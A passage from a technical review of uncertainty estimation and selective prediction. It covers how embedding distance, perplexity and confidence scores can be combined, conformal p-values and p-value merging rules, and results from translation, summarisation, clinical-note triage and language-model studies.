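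In selective prediction on images, the joint ranking of Mahalanobis distance and three uncertainty scores from groups of four networks was robust but didn't beat the best single signal. Averaged over three datasets, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (higher is better) was 0.933 for the combination, 0.935 for the best of the three uncertainty scores, and 0.822 for Mahalanobis distance. The combination needed no labels, so it suits an operator who doesn't know in advance which signal will fail.

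Vazhentsev and other colleagues revised HUQ in 2025, under the name HUQ-2, in their work on medical texts. HUQ-2 has a constant, $c$, that determines how it treats inputs flagged by both signals. Arithmetic on the published formula shows how much depends on its value. With equal weights on the two signals:

- At $c = 1$, an input ranked most uncertain by both signals scores zero.
- At $c = 2$, it ties with an input flagged by one signal alone.
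- At $c = 3$, it scores higher than an input flagged by one signal alone.

On the second platform, the classifier was most often wrong about posts that were both far from the training data and low in confidence. If the most extreme of these posts scored zero, they would be the first to be labelled automatically. At $c = 2$, they would be no more likely to reach a moderator than posts with only one of these traits, despite their higher error rate. Anyone who adopts HUQ-2 for this kind of data should therefore use a value of $c$ above 2, unless labelled data gives a reason not to.

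## Can several scores be combined with a guaranteed error rate?

A rank sum orders posts but doesn't guarantee an error rate. A platform might want to guarantee that at most 5% of ordinary posts will go to a moderator by mistake, but HUQ and the other rank fusions don't provide a way to find the threshold that would achieve this. Statisticians use p-values for such guarantees, and a percentile rank is almost a p-value.

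### From a rank to a p-value

Take a calibration set of $n$ familiar posts that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the distance, and a score $s$ that is higher for more doubtful posts. The conformal p-value of a new post $x$ is the share of posts, counting the new one, whose score is at least as high:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}|}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 calibration posts are at least as far from the training data as the new post, the new post's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02.

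The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration posts and the new post were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. A familiar new post is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when the posts are ranked by distance, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 farthest. A platform that flags every post with a p-value of 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar posts. The guarantee doesn't require Gaussian embeddings or a useful score, but a useless score would catch only about 5% of unfamiliar posts.

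The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the platform might have collected, but the platform has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the real rate varies between sets. With 100 calibration examples and a nominal rate of 10%, the real rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 examples, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. Lower rates are harder to control. At a nominal 1%, the real rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 examples.

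Their remedy raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The correction catches fewer outliers, and the size of this loss varied a lot across their seven datasets, all of them tables of numbers. The share of outliers caught fell from 68% to 61% on credit card transactions and from 42% to 10% on a dataset of digits.

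If $R$ is the share of the $n$ calibration posts with a lower score, then $\hat p = 1 - nR/(n+1)$, which is close to $1-R$ when $n$ is large. Adding two percentile ranks therefore ranks posts in the reverse order of averaging their two p-values. The average of two p-values isn't itself a p-value, though, and a rank sum doesn't correct for this. If the two p-values are independent, only 0.5% of familiar posts have an average of 0.05 or less, compared with about 5% for a single p-value.

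### Merging two p-values

Suppose each post has two p-values, one for its distance and one for its softmax uncertainty, and both test the hypothesis that the post is familiar. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) points out that very different scores are much easier to combine once they are p-values, and lists several standard rules for combining them. Here $p_{(1)}$ is the post's smaller p-value and $p_{(2)}$ is the larger.

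- **Bonferroni** doubles the smaller one, giving $2p_{(1)}$.
- **Simes** takes the lower of $2p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$, so two moderately small p-values can also trigger an alarm.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** finds the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le i\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of tests and $\alpha$ the target rate, and rejects the $i$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If a single rejection is enough to flag the post, the decision is the same as with Simes.
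- **Benjamini-Yekutieli** multiplies the Simes value by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, which is 1.5 for two scores. This covers any dependence between them.
- **Fisher** adds logarithms. If the p-values are independent, $-2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2)$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for familiar posts. With $P = p_1p_2$, the combined p-value is $P(1-\ln P)$.

Suppose a post has p-values of 0.03 for distance and 0.04 for softmax uncertainty. Bonferroni gives 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, and Simes gives 0.04, the lower of 0.06 and 0.04. For Fisher, the product is 0.0012 and its natural logarithm is −6.73, so the combined p-value is 0.0012 × (1 + 6.73) = 0.009. The table adds a second post that is very far from the training data but has ordinary confidence.

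| Rule | Post with 0.03 and 0.04 | Post with 0.01 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Simes, Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Fisher | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Average, corrected assuming independence | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| Average, doubled to cover any dependence | 0.07 | 0.61 |

At the 5% level, Simes and Fisher flag both posts. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Yekutieli flag only the second. The average corrected for independence flags only the first. Like the rank sum, it can't flag a post on one extreme signal if the other is ordinary.

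Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same objection to plain sums. Suppose two independent scores follow standard Gaussians on familiar inputs, and unfamiliar inputs raise one by a unit and lower the other by a unit. The sum then has the same distribution for both kinds of input, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Similarly, a confident mistake far from the training data has a high distance but a low softmax uncertainty. If unfamiliar inputs instead raise both scores by a unit, the sum detects them better than a rule that flags an input when any one p-value is small. Nobody can pick the best rule without knowing which mistakes to expect.

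A small calibration set can also make a rule useless, because no conformal p-value is lower than $1/(n+1)$. With 30 calibration posts, the minimum is 0.032. With two scores at the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.025 or lower, so it would never flag anything.

### What correlation does to the guarantee

Distance and confidence are usually correlated, as they were on the two hypothetical platforms. The table shows how much this can matter. It gives the actual share of familiar posts flagged at a 5% target when the two p-values are independent and in the extreme case where both scores order the posts identically.

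| Rule | Independent scores | Identical order |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Simes, Benjamini-Hochberg | 5% | 5% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Fisher | 5% | 9.3% |
| Average, corrected assuming independence | 5% | 15.8% |
| Average, doubled to cover any dependence | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Bonferroni's error rate never exceeds the target under any dependence, but it is only half the target when the scores agree. Simes also stays within the target under the usual kinds of positive dependence, but its error rate can reach 7.5% if one p-value tends to be large when the other is very small. If the scores are positively correlated, Fisher's method counts the same evidence twice, which raises its error rate, and averaging raises it even more.

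*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) applies Brown's 1975 correction to Fisher's method. For two independent p-values, Fisher's statistic has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8 on familiar inputs. Correlation doesn't change the mean but raises the variance, up to 16 if the p-values are identical. Brown's correction estimates the variance from familiar data and replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one that has the right mean and variance. For identical p-values, this lowers the error rate from 9.3% to exactly 5%. The correction changes only the threshold, so the order of the inputs and any AUROC stay the same.

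A simpler approach is to combine the signals first and then calibrate the result. A rank sum, a HUQ score or Fisher's statistic is itself a score, so an operator can compute it on a fresh set of familiar posts and take a single conformal p-value from that. The fresh posts already reflect any correlation between the two signals, so the guarantee needs no further correction. This approach requires a second held-out set, because the operator must fix the reference set for the ranks and the weight between them beforehand, but that seems a small drawback with only two scores. The rules for merging p-values make more sense when calibration data are scarce, or when a moderator wants to know which signal caused the abstention.

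The p-values of different posts are also dependent, because all posts in a batch share one calibration set of $n$ posts. If that set happens to contain unusually low distances, every p-value in the batch comes out too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the p-values of any two familiar posts is only $1/(n+2)$, but the effect accumulates over a large batch. Suppose a platform uses Fisher's method to test whether a batch contains anything unfamiliar, and the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. When both are large, a nominal 5% test flags 20.5% of wholly familiar batches. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which flags individual posts, still keeps the average share of familiar posts among those flagged at or below the target.

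### Results on images

Magesh and colleagues designed their test to withstand both an unknown dependence between scores and an unlucky calibration set. With $K$ scores, it flags an input if, for any $i$,

$$\hat p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/j}$$

The sum accounts for dependence between the scores, and $\epsilon$ leaves a margin for variation between calibration sets. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets. These corrections make the test stricter. With two scores, a 5% target and $\epsilon = 1$, it flags a post only if the smaller p-value is at most 0.008 or both are at most 0.017, so it would flag neither of the two example posts.

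The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet, with 5,000 calibration images. One set of tests used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and four other image collections as the unfamiliar data. The scores were Mahalanobis distances at four or five layers, deviations in the correlations between features at the same layers, and energy, a confidence-like score computed from the raw class outputs. The table shows the range of detection rates across the four collections when 10% of familiar images are wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

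| Score | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 88–98% | 93–96% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, and energy | 92–98% | 94–98% |
| All scores | 97–98% | 95–98% |

The full combination was much steadier than any single score, which matters when an operator can't predict what inputs will arrive. But a large part of the gain came from measuring distance at several layers. Adding energy to those distances raised ResNet34's detection rate from 88% to 92% on one collection and changed it by less than half a point on the other three. A vote that flagged an image when at least half of the scores were above their thresholds caught only 81–91% with ResNet34, because one or two extreme scores weren't enough to flag an image.

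Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested them on eight unfamiliar datasets. The scores included top-class probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8% |
| Average of p-values | 89.3% |
| Average of raw scores, standardised | 89.3% |
| Simes | 89.2% |
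| Smallest p-value | 88.5% |
| Best single score | 88.4% |
| Top-class probability | 83.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6% |

Converting scores to p-values before averaging them made no difference here. Fisher's method gained half a point over either average, but its main advantage was consistency. It ranked among the top four methods on every dataset, while several single scores came first on one dataset and failed badly on another. Dropping the weakest score didn't necessarily help. The best four scores for the hardest dataset, chosen with hindsight, included top-class probability and relative Mahalanobis distance. Those four reached 79.7% there, compared with 75.8% for Fisher's method with all 14 scores.

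None of these three studies used text, and all of them measured the detection of unfamiliar inputs rather than mistakes.

### Which error rate does the guarantee cover?

A limit on false alarms caps the share of familiar inputs that are flagged, but not the error rate among those that are accepted. Suppose 1,000 familiar posts include 100 with wrong labels, and a test with a 5% limit flags 50 posts, which meets the limit whichever posts they are. If all 50 have wrong labels, the error rate among the accepted posts is 50/950 = 5.3%. If none do, it is 100/950 = 10.5%.

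Conformal selection limits the share of bad outputs among those released. Jin and Candès introduced the method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). Their main example is drug discovery, where a laboratory wants most of the compounds it selects for testing to turn out active. Prediction sets that contain the truth 90% of the time don't guarantee this, because the 10% of failures may be concentrated among the selected compounds.

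For a language model, the null hypothesis is now that an answer is wrong, so a small p-value is a reason to release it. Calibration needs $n$ past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. If $s$ is any uncertainty score, including a combined one, the p-value of new answer $j$ is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{answer } i \text{ was wrong and } s_i \le s_j\}|}{n+1}$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then decides how many of the new answers to release. Suppose there are 999 calibration answers, 100 new ones, and a target of 10% wrong answers among those released. The system can release the 60 safest new answers if the p-value of the 60th is at most 60 × 0.1/100 = 0.06. If 49 wrong calibration answers scored at least as safe as the 60th, its p-value is 50/1,000 = 0.05, which is low enough. About 5% of all answers are wrong and look this safe, so a batch of 100 should contain about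 five of them, or 8% of the 60 released.

The p-values depend on one another because they share calibration answers, but the procedure still controls the expected share of bad selections, as *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) explains. A better score lets the system release more answers under the same guarantee, which is how adding distance to confidence could help. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the approach to language model outputs, using a trained predictor of output quality to supply the score.

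A bound on selective risk applies to one fixed threshold. Gogulapati's upper bound on the error rate, described earlier, is an example. With high probability over the calibration set, it holds for all later inputs from the same distribution. Conformal selection changes its threshold with each batch, and its guarantee holds on average over batches and calibration sets. Some methods bound only the generalised risk, which counts accepted mistakes as a share of all inputs. If that bound is 5% and the model answers half of its questions, the selective risk can reach 10%.

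### What survives a shift

The limit on false alarms still holds when unfamiliar inputs arrive, because it concerns only familiar ones. If a platform compares each post with a fixed calibration set, a wave of spam doesn't change an ordinary post's chance of being flagged. The limit fails if the ordinary posts change, for example because users adopt new slang. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will catch the spam. Magesh and colleagues note that a detection rate can't be guaranteed without information about the unfamiliar inputs.

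Conformal selection and bounds on selective risk are more fragile, because they assume that new inputs resemble the labelled calibration examples. On the second hypothetical platform, the classifier was right on 95% of near posts and 70% of far posts when its confidence was 0.9. If it answers 800 near posts and 200 far ones at that confidence, its error rate is 10%. If far posts rise to half of the total, the error rate becomes 17.5%, which exceeds a 12% bound that was valid on the calibration data.

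Weighting can restore the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed, and not the chance of error on each kind of input. In this example, each far calibration post would count 2.5 times and each near one 0.625 times. *ConfHit* (2026) points to such extensions for both single p-values and multiple testing. They require the ratio of the new input density to the old, which also had to be guessed or learned for the cost-based abstention rule.

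Filtering by distance can also preserve the error bound directly. If the platform answered only near posts with a confidence of 0.9, its error rate would stay at 5% however many far posts arrived, although it would abstain more often.

### Two systems for text

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use distance to adjust a language model's confidence before calibrating a threshold. They record how each generated token's embedding changes from layer to layer: how much the feed-forward blocks contribute, how far the embedding rotates, and its angle to the average directions of past correct and incorrect answers. They use these measurements to compute two Mahalanobis distances, one to tokens from correct answers and one to tokens from incorrect answers. Heng and Soh subtracted one such distance from the other, whereas Xu, Chen and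 colleagues train a set of decision trees to combine both distances with the model's confidence in the token. The perplexity formula turns the adjusted confidences into one score per answer.

With the small model Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the score had the highest error AUROC on all six question-answering and reasoning datasets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.60 for perplexity and 0.70 for the best competing score. On CommonsenseQA it barely beat perplexity, 0.72 to 0.71. When the model didn't abstain, an average of 75.0% of its answers were correct. The trees and distances were trained on 80% of each dataset's labelled questions, while most of the competing scores use no labels, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distance. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the experiment doesn't test the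 method under distribution shift.

The method's first guarantee is about coverage. If the operator wants the model to answer half of its questions, it will answer between 50% and just over 50% of them on average, whether the answers are right or wrong. The second is a lower bound on the share of correct answers among those given:

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the chosen coverage, $c$ is the number of correct answers among the $n$ calibration questions, and $1-\beta$ is roughly the share of those that fall below the uncertainty threshold. If 600 of 999 answers are correct, coverage is 50%, and 80% of the correct answers fall below the threshold, the bound is about 0.96.

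This second guarantee has a gap because its derivation treats $c/n$, the accuracy on the calibration questions, as the model's true accuracy. The two are equal only on average. If the true accuracy is 60% and there are 100 calibration questions, $c/n$ will typically differ from it by about five percentage points, and when $c/n$ is an overestimate, the bound is too high. In Xu and colleagues' test on simple factual questions, the observed accuracy stayed above the bound. An operator who needs a firm limit would do better to put a statistical bound on the error rate at the chosen threshold, as Gogulapati does.

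*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) uses embedding distance as a veto. Its system reads patients' notes from a hospital near Madrid and looks for signs that a doctor should suspect HIV. It computes a conformal p-value for each of the two labels, "suspect" and "non-suspect", using calibration patients who have that label, and keeps a label if its p-value is above the chosen level. The system decides only if exactly one label remains and the embedding is close enough to one of the centres of the predicted class; otherwise the patient goes to a doctor. The distance limit is the 99th percentile among correctly classified validation patients, so in effect the veto applies when a distance p-value falls below 0.01.

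At a level of 5%, the conformal step should keep the share of true suspects who receive an automatic "non-suspect" to at most 5% on average, provided that new patients resemble the calibration patients. Adding the veto can't break this limit, however strongly distance and confidence are correlated, because the veto only removes automatic decisions. But the limit doesn't bound selective risk, which is the error rate among the automatic decisions that remain. The veto could even raise that rate if it mostly removed correct decisions.

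The held-out test set had 1,373 patients, of whom 218 were suspects. The table shows how each part of the system performed at the 5% level. F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, because missing a suspect is the worse mistake.

| Check | Decided automatically | F2 on those patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 98.8% | 0.831 (0.785–0.872) |
| Conformal only | 92.6% | 0.902 (0.875–0.926) |
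| Both | 91.3% | 0.913 (0.888–0.935) |

Morales-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that both checks are necessary, but their table supports this only for the conformal check. The veto sent about 18 more patients to a doctor and raised F2 by 0.011, well within the uncertainty. A stricter veto at the 90th percentile raised F2 to 0.945, but the share of true suspects sent to a doctor roughly doubled from 10% to 20%.

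The veto did react to unusual records. Among the patients it sent to a doctor, the words that most influenced the classifier included psychiatric diagnoses and the name of a contraceptive implant, neither of which had mattered much for the validation patients. But all the patients came from one hospital, so the test contained few unfamiliar records. Notes from a second hospital would test the veto properly, although Morales-Sánchez and colleagues expect the distance limits would need recalibrating there first.

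## Does embedding distance help decide when to withhold a summary or translation?

Ren and colleagues tested their models on text from many unfamiliar sources, which the clinical-notes study did not do. They trained a summariser on BBC articles and a translator on English-French sentence pairs. The summariser sometimes responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". One of these articles was about a man who jumped into a creek in Kansas City to escape the police, and human raters gave that summary 1 out of 5.

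### The models, distances and ratings

The summariser is PEGASUS, a model with an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. Its training data, XSum, pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary. The shifted inputs include articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, stories from Reddit, and SAMSum, a set of casual chat dialogues. The translator is a smaller encoder-decoder model. Its shifted inputs include other news text, legal and medical documents, the Koran, software texts, film subtitles and Reddit comments.

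Ren and colleagues compute an input distance and an output distance for each model, both relative Mahalanobis distances. For the output distance, the main Gaussian describes the reference summaries or translations in the training data. For the background Gaussian, they run the model on general web text and embed its outputs. This requires no reference outputs for the web text, and the background includes the faults the model shows on unfamiliar text. A summary that looks more like the web-text outputs than like a proper BBC summary has a high output distance. The output distance therefore partly measures bad writing, and it somewhat resembles Heng and Soh's comparison of distances to correct and incorrect examples.

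Ren and colleagues graded translations with BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and gives it a score, normally between 0 and 1. Automatic grades are less reliable for summaries, because a good one-sentence summary in the BBC's style overlaps little with CNN's longer summaries. They therefore had three people rate each of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale of 1 to 5, and used the median rating.

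### Why perplexity fails on unfamiliar text

Ren and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well a score predicts quality. It is the share of output pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. For BBC articles, the correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256, so perplexity ordered about 63% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. The correlation was 0.186 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.081 for Reddit stories and 0.068 for SAMSum dialogues. With 100 summaries per source, a score unrelated to quality would often reach 0.07 by chance.

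A low perplexity means that the model gave its own words high probability. On BBC articles, predictable words tend to make a good summary, because the model was trained to give high probability to the reference summaries. On other text, words can be predictable for reasons that have little to do with quality, for example because they form a stock sentence that could follow any article or are copied from the article itself. In two of the three CNN and Daily Mail summaries with the best combined scores, the model had copied sentences from the article. Raters gave both summaries 4 out of 5, so copying isn't necessarily bad. Copying may help explain why perplexity was generally lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones.

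Unfamiliar text weakens the correlation between perplexity and output quality less in translation than in summarization. The correlation with BLEURT, a translation quality score, was 0.309 on familiar sentences and about 0.22 on medical texts, the Koran, software texts and subtitles. It was higher than 0.309 on legal texts and Reddit comments.

### Adding distance to perplexity

Ren and colleagues combine perplexity and embedding distance in two ways. The first adds their percentile ranks, like HUQ's weighted sum with equal weights and no special rules for familiar inputs. The second is a linear regression on perplexity and both distances, fitted on a random 10% of the data to predict an automatic quality score. For summaries, that score was ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary.

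The table gives correlations with human ratings for summaries and with BLEURT for translations. The external checkers are separate models. One tests whether the article implies the summary, and the other, COMET, estimates translation quality without a reference translation.

| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar only | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
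| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and input distance | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |
| External checker | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

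Adding embedding distance to model confidence barely helps on familiar text. The best rank sum slightly lowers the correlation for BBC summaries, from 0.256 to 0.250, and raises it for translations from 0.309 to 0.323. Nearly all the gain appears when the test mixes familiar and shifted text, where the correlation rises from 0.300 to 0.415 for summaries and from 0.286 to 0.361 for translations. Fitting a regression to graded examples was not clearly better than adding ranks.

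For summaries, it's less certain that the combination beats distance alone. With 400 ratings, the sampling error on each correlation is about 0.03, the same as the gap between the correlations for the rank sum and the output distance.

### Between sources or within them?

A score can do well on a mixed test set by distinguishing sources the model handles badly from those it handles well, even if it can't distinguish bad outputs from good ones within any one source. The next table therefore shows the four sources of summaries separately, with ratings rescaled so that 5 out of 5 becomes 1.

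| Source | Average rating | Perplexity | Input distance | Output distance | Rank sum, perplexity and output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 0.70 | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.62 | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit | 0.45 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| SAMSum | 0.38 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 | 0.237 |

Input distance is nearly useless within three of the four sources. Its correlation of 0.336 on the full mix arises because chats and Reddit stories lie far from BBC articles and get much worse summaries. Output distance also works to some extent within the shifted sources, as expected if it picks up faults in the summary itself. For summaries, some of the benefit of combining distance with confidence would therefore probably remain if all the inputs came from one unfamiliar source. With only 100 ratings per source, we can't say how much.

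The translation results are less encouraging on this point. Averaged over the ten separate sources, the correlation is 0.30 both for perplexity alone and for the rank sum of perplexity and input distance. The sum does a little better on some sources but clearly worse on the Koran (0.161 against 0.222) and software texts (0.154 against 0.225). The sum's advantage on the mixed sources comes entirely from distinguishing between them. An operator who receives only software texts would do better with perplexity alone.

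### What happens as the model abstains more

Ren and colleagues plotted output quality against abstention rate, and the combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every rate for both summarisation and translation. With the rank sum, the summariser withholds summaries of chats and Reddit stories first, and it keeps nearly all the summaries of news articles until it abstains on about 30% of inputs.

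The areas under these curves differ by only a few per cent. For summaries, the area is 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with output distance and 0.478 with their rank sum. These areas apparently leave out the highest abstention rates, since the average rating without any abstention was 0.54, so they are mainly useful for comparing methods. For translations, the area is 0.627 with perplexity, 0.623 with input distance and 0.647 with the rank sum, slightly above COMET's 0.644.

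Which signal works better alone depends on the task. For summaries, embedding distance beats perplexity at almost all abstention rates. For translations, perplexity is better until the model withholds about 65% of its output, and distance is better after that. Few translation services could withhold that much, so perplexity is the more useful single signal for translation.

The crossover is probably due largely to which texts were in the test. With ten sources of equal size, 35% of the translations amount to three and a half sources. The legal texts, the familiar sentences and one set of news articles from 2014 have the smallest input distances. They also have the three highest average BLEURT scores, so at high abstention rates, abstaining by distance happens to keep the sources that the model translates best.

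The legal texts come from a different collection than the training data, but in embedding distance they lie closer to it than the familiar test sentences do. The AUROC for detecting them as shifted is 0.389, worse than guessing. To explain this, Ren and colleagues compared vocabularies and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occur in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the familiar test sentences. The model translates legal texts better than any other source, with an average BLEURT of 0.78 against 0.67 for familiar sentences. The low AUROC is a failure to detect shift, but withholding those translations would have been a mistake.

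The 2014 news articles show the opposite problem. Input distance separates them from familiar sentences with an AUROC of 0.80, although the model translates them better (0.73). An operator who used distance alone would withhold many good translations.

A score that is better at detecting unfamiliar text can be worse for deciding when to abstain. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell embeddings of the training data from embeddings of web text. Using output embeddings, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.958 for the relative distance. But its scores correlated less with human ratings across all sources (0.213, against 0.385 for the relative distance). The classifier gives Reddit stories and news from other publishers similar scores, because it learns only to separate familiar text from everything else. The relative distance places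 other news between BBC articles and Reddit stories, and the quality of the summaries follows the same order.

### Later tests in translation

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) measured how filtering inputs by Mahalanobis distance affects translation quality. They tested small translation models, each built for one language pair, on legal, medical or news text in the language the model knows (domain shift) and on text in a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish (language shift). They set each threshold to withhold about 20% of familiar inputs and graded the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

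| Filter | BLEU, domain shift | Withheld | BLEU, language shift | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 0% | 50.1 | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.4 | 36.5% | 55.3 | 30.4% |
| Average log-probability per token | 50.9 | 21.1% | 59.7 | 30.0% |

Under domain shift, filtering by distance withheld more than a third of the translations and left the rest slightly worse on average. The filter detected the shift, removing 63% of the shifted inputs. But the models translated those inputs almost as well as familiar ones, with a BLEU of 43.3 against 46.9, so there was little to gain from removing them. Under language shift, BLEU on the shifted inputs was only 18.3, and one Catalan sentence came back untranslated. Filtering by distance helped there, but filtering by token probabilities, which gives the same ranking as perplexity, helped nearly twice as much.

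This result is mostly consistent with Ren and colleagues, who also found perplexity better than distance for translation at ordinary abstention rates. Darrin and colleagues also appear to use the plain Mahalanobis distance, without a background Gaussian, and its correlation with BLEU over all inputs was close to zero (−0.09). In Ren and colleagues' data, the plain input distance correlated at 0.007 with translation quality, compared with 0.195 for the relative version. Darrin and colleagues' comparison also somewhat favours token probabilities, because they gave the model extra training on development data for that filter only. They didn't test a sum of the two signals.

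### Later tests of shift detection

Other studies have also tested the detection of out-of-domain inputs. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) tested three other encoder-decoder models on translation, summarisation and question answering. Mahalanobis distance was usually the best detector, ahead of sequence probability and of ensembles, which average several models. When an English-German translation model received French, most of the ensemble scores were worse than guessing at detecting it. The study left selective prediction to future work.

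Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, reran both of Ren and colleagues' tasks with newly trained models. They confirm that perplexity is a poor detector for summaries, with an average AUROC of 0.64 over four shifted sources, compared with 0.86 for the plain output distance. Their translation results are very different from those of the earlier study. Perplexity averages 0.72 and the plain output distance 0.71, and on software texts perplexity has an AUROC of 0.91, compared with Ren and colleagues' 0.34.

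Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of acceptable outputs. An article has many good summaries, so the model spreads its probability over them even when nothing is wrong. A sentence has fewer good translations, so spread-out probability is a better sign that something is wrong. But this can't explain why two translation models trained on the same data behave so differently. Training length may matter, since Hofmann and colleagues trained their model for 100,000 steps and Ren and colleagues trained theirs for two million. How badly perplexity fails seems to vary from model to model, so an operator should check it on the model in use.

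AP-OOD addresses a weakness in the embedding, which is an average over tokens. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages and learns from familiar text which tokens each should emphasise. With thresholds that accept 95% of BBC articles, the plain input distance accepts 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepts 13%. It is unclear whether AP-OOD would improve abstention, since the experiments measure only detection and the logistic regression was also an excellent detector.

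### Predicting quality directly

Another approach is to train a small network to predict output quality from the embedding, instead of measuring how unfamiliar the embedding is. Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2023) do this for translation and speech recognition in *Who Needs Decoders?*. They leave the encoder unchanged, average its vectors over the input, and train a three-layer network to predict how good the translation will be, or how many words the speech recogniser will get wrong. Filtering out poor outputs with these predictions worked better than using the model's own uncertainty.

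The prediction uses only the input, so the system can abstain before it generates anything. For one translation test set, the largest predictor took 18 seconds, while generating the translations took nearly 14 minutes. But training the predictor requires reference translations or transcripts, while the rank sum needs no graded outputs.

Research on hallucinations, meaning translations that have little to do with the source, also gives some support for combining signals. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a method that flags a translation if its attention pattern, the weights the model gives to each source word as it translates, is far from those of good translations. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) reports that combining several hallucination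 detectors consistently outperformed earlier methods on two human-labelled datasets.

None of these later studies adds embedding distance to perplexity and measures the quality of the outputs that aren't withheld, so the evidence for using that sum with encoder-decoder models still comes from two experiments by Ren and colleagues. They expected the method to also work for decoder-only models such as GPT-3, but didn't test any.

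## Does the combination hold up in large language models?

Ren and colleagues' summariser and translator were each trained on one task from one known dataset, so it was clear what "far from the training data" meant. A general-purpose model such as Llama is trained on a vast amount of text, which its developer usually doesn't release. Distance from that text would be a poor guide to mistakes anyway, because the model probably performs badly on some of the tasks that appear in it.

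In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) measure how far an answer is from the model's own good answers. An operator collects a few thousand prompts, grades the model's answers, and uses the good ones as the reference set. A large distance means that the model's internal representation of an answer differs from those of answers it got right. Heng and Soh also measured distances to correct examples, but compared them with distances to incorrect ones, as Xu and colleagues later did for tokens.

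### From token distances to a predicted grade

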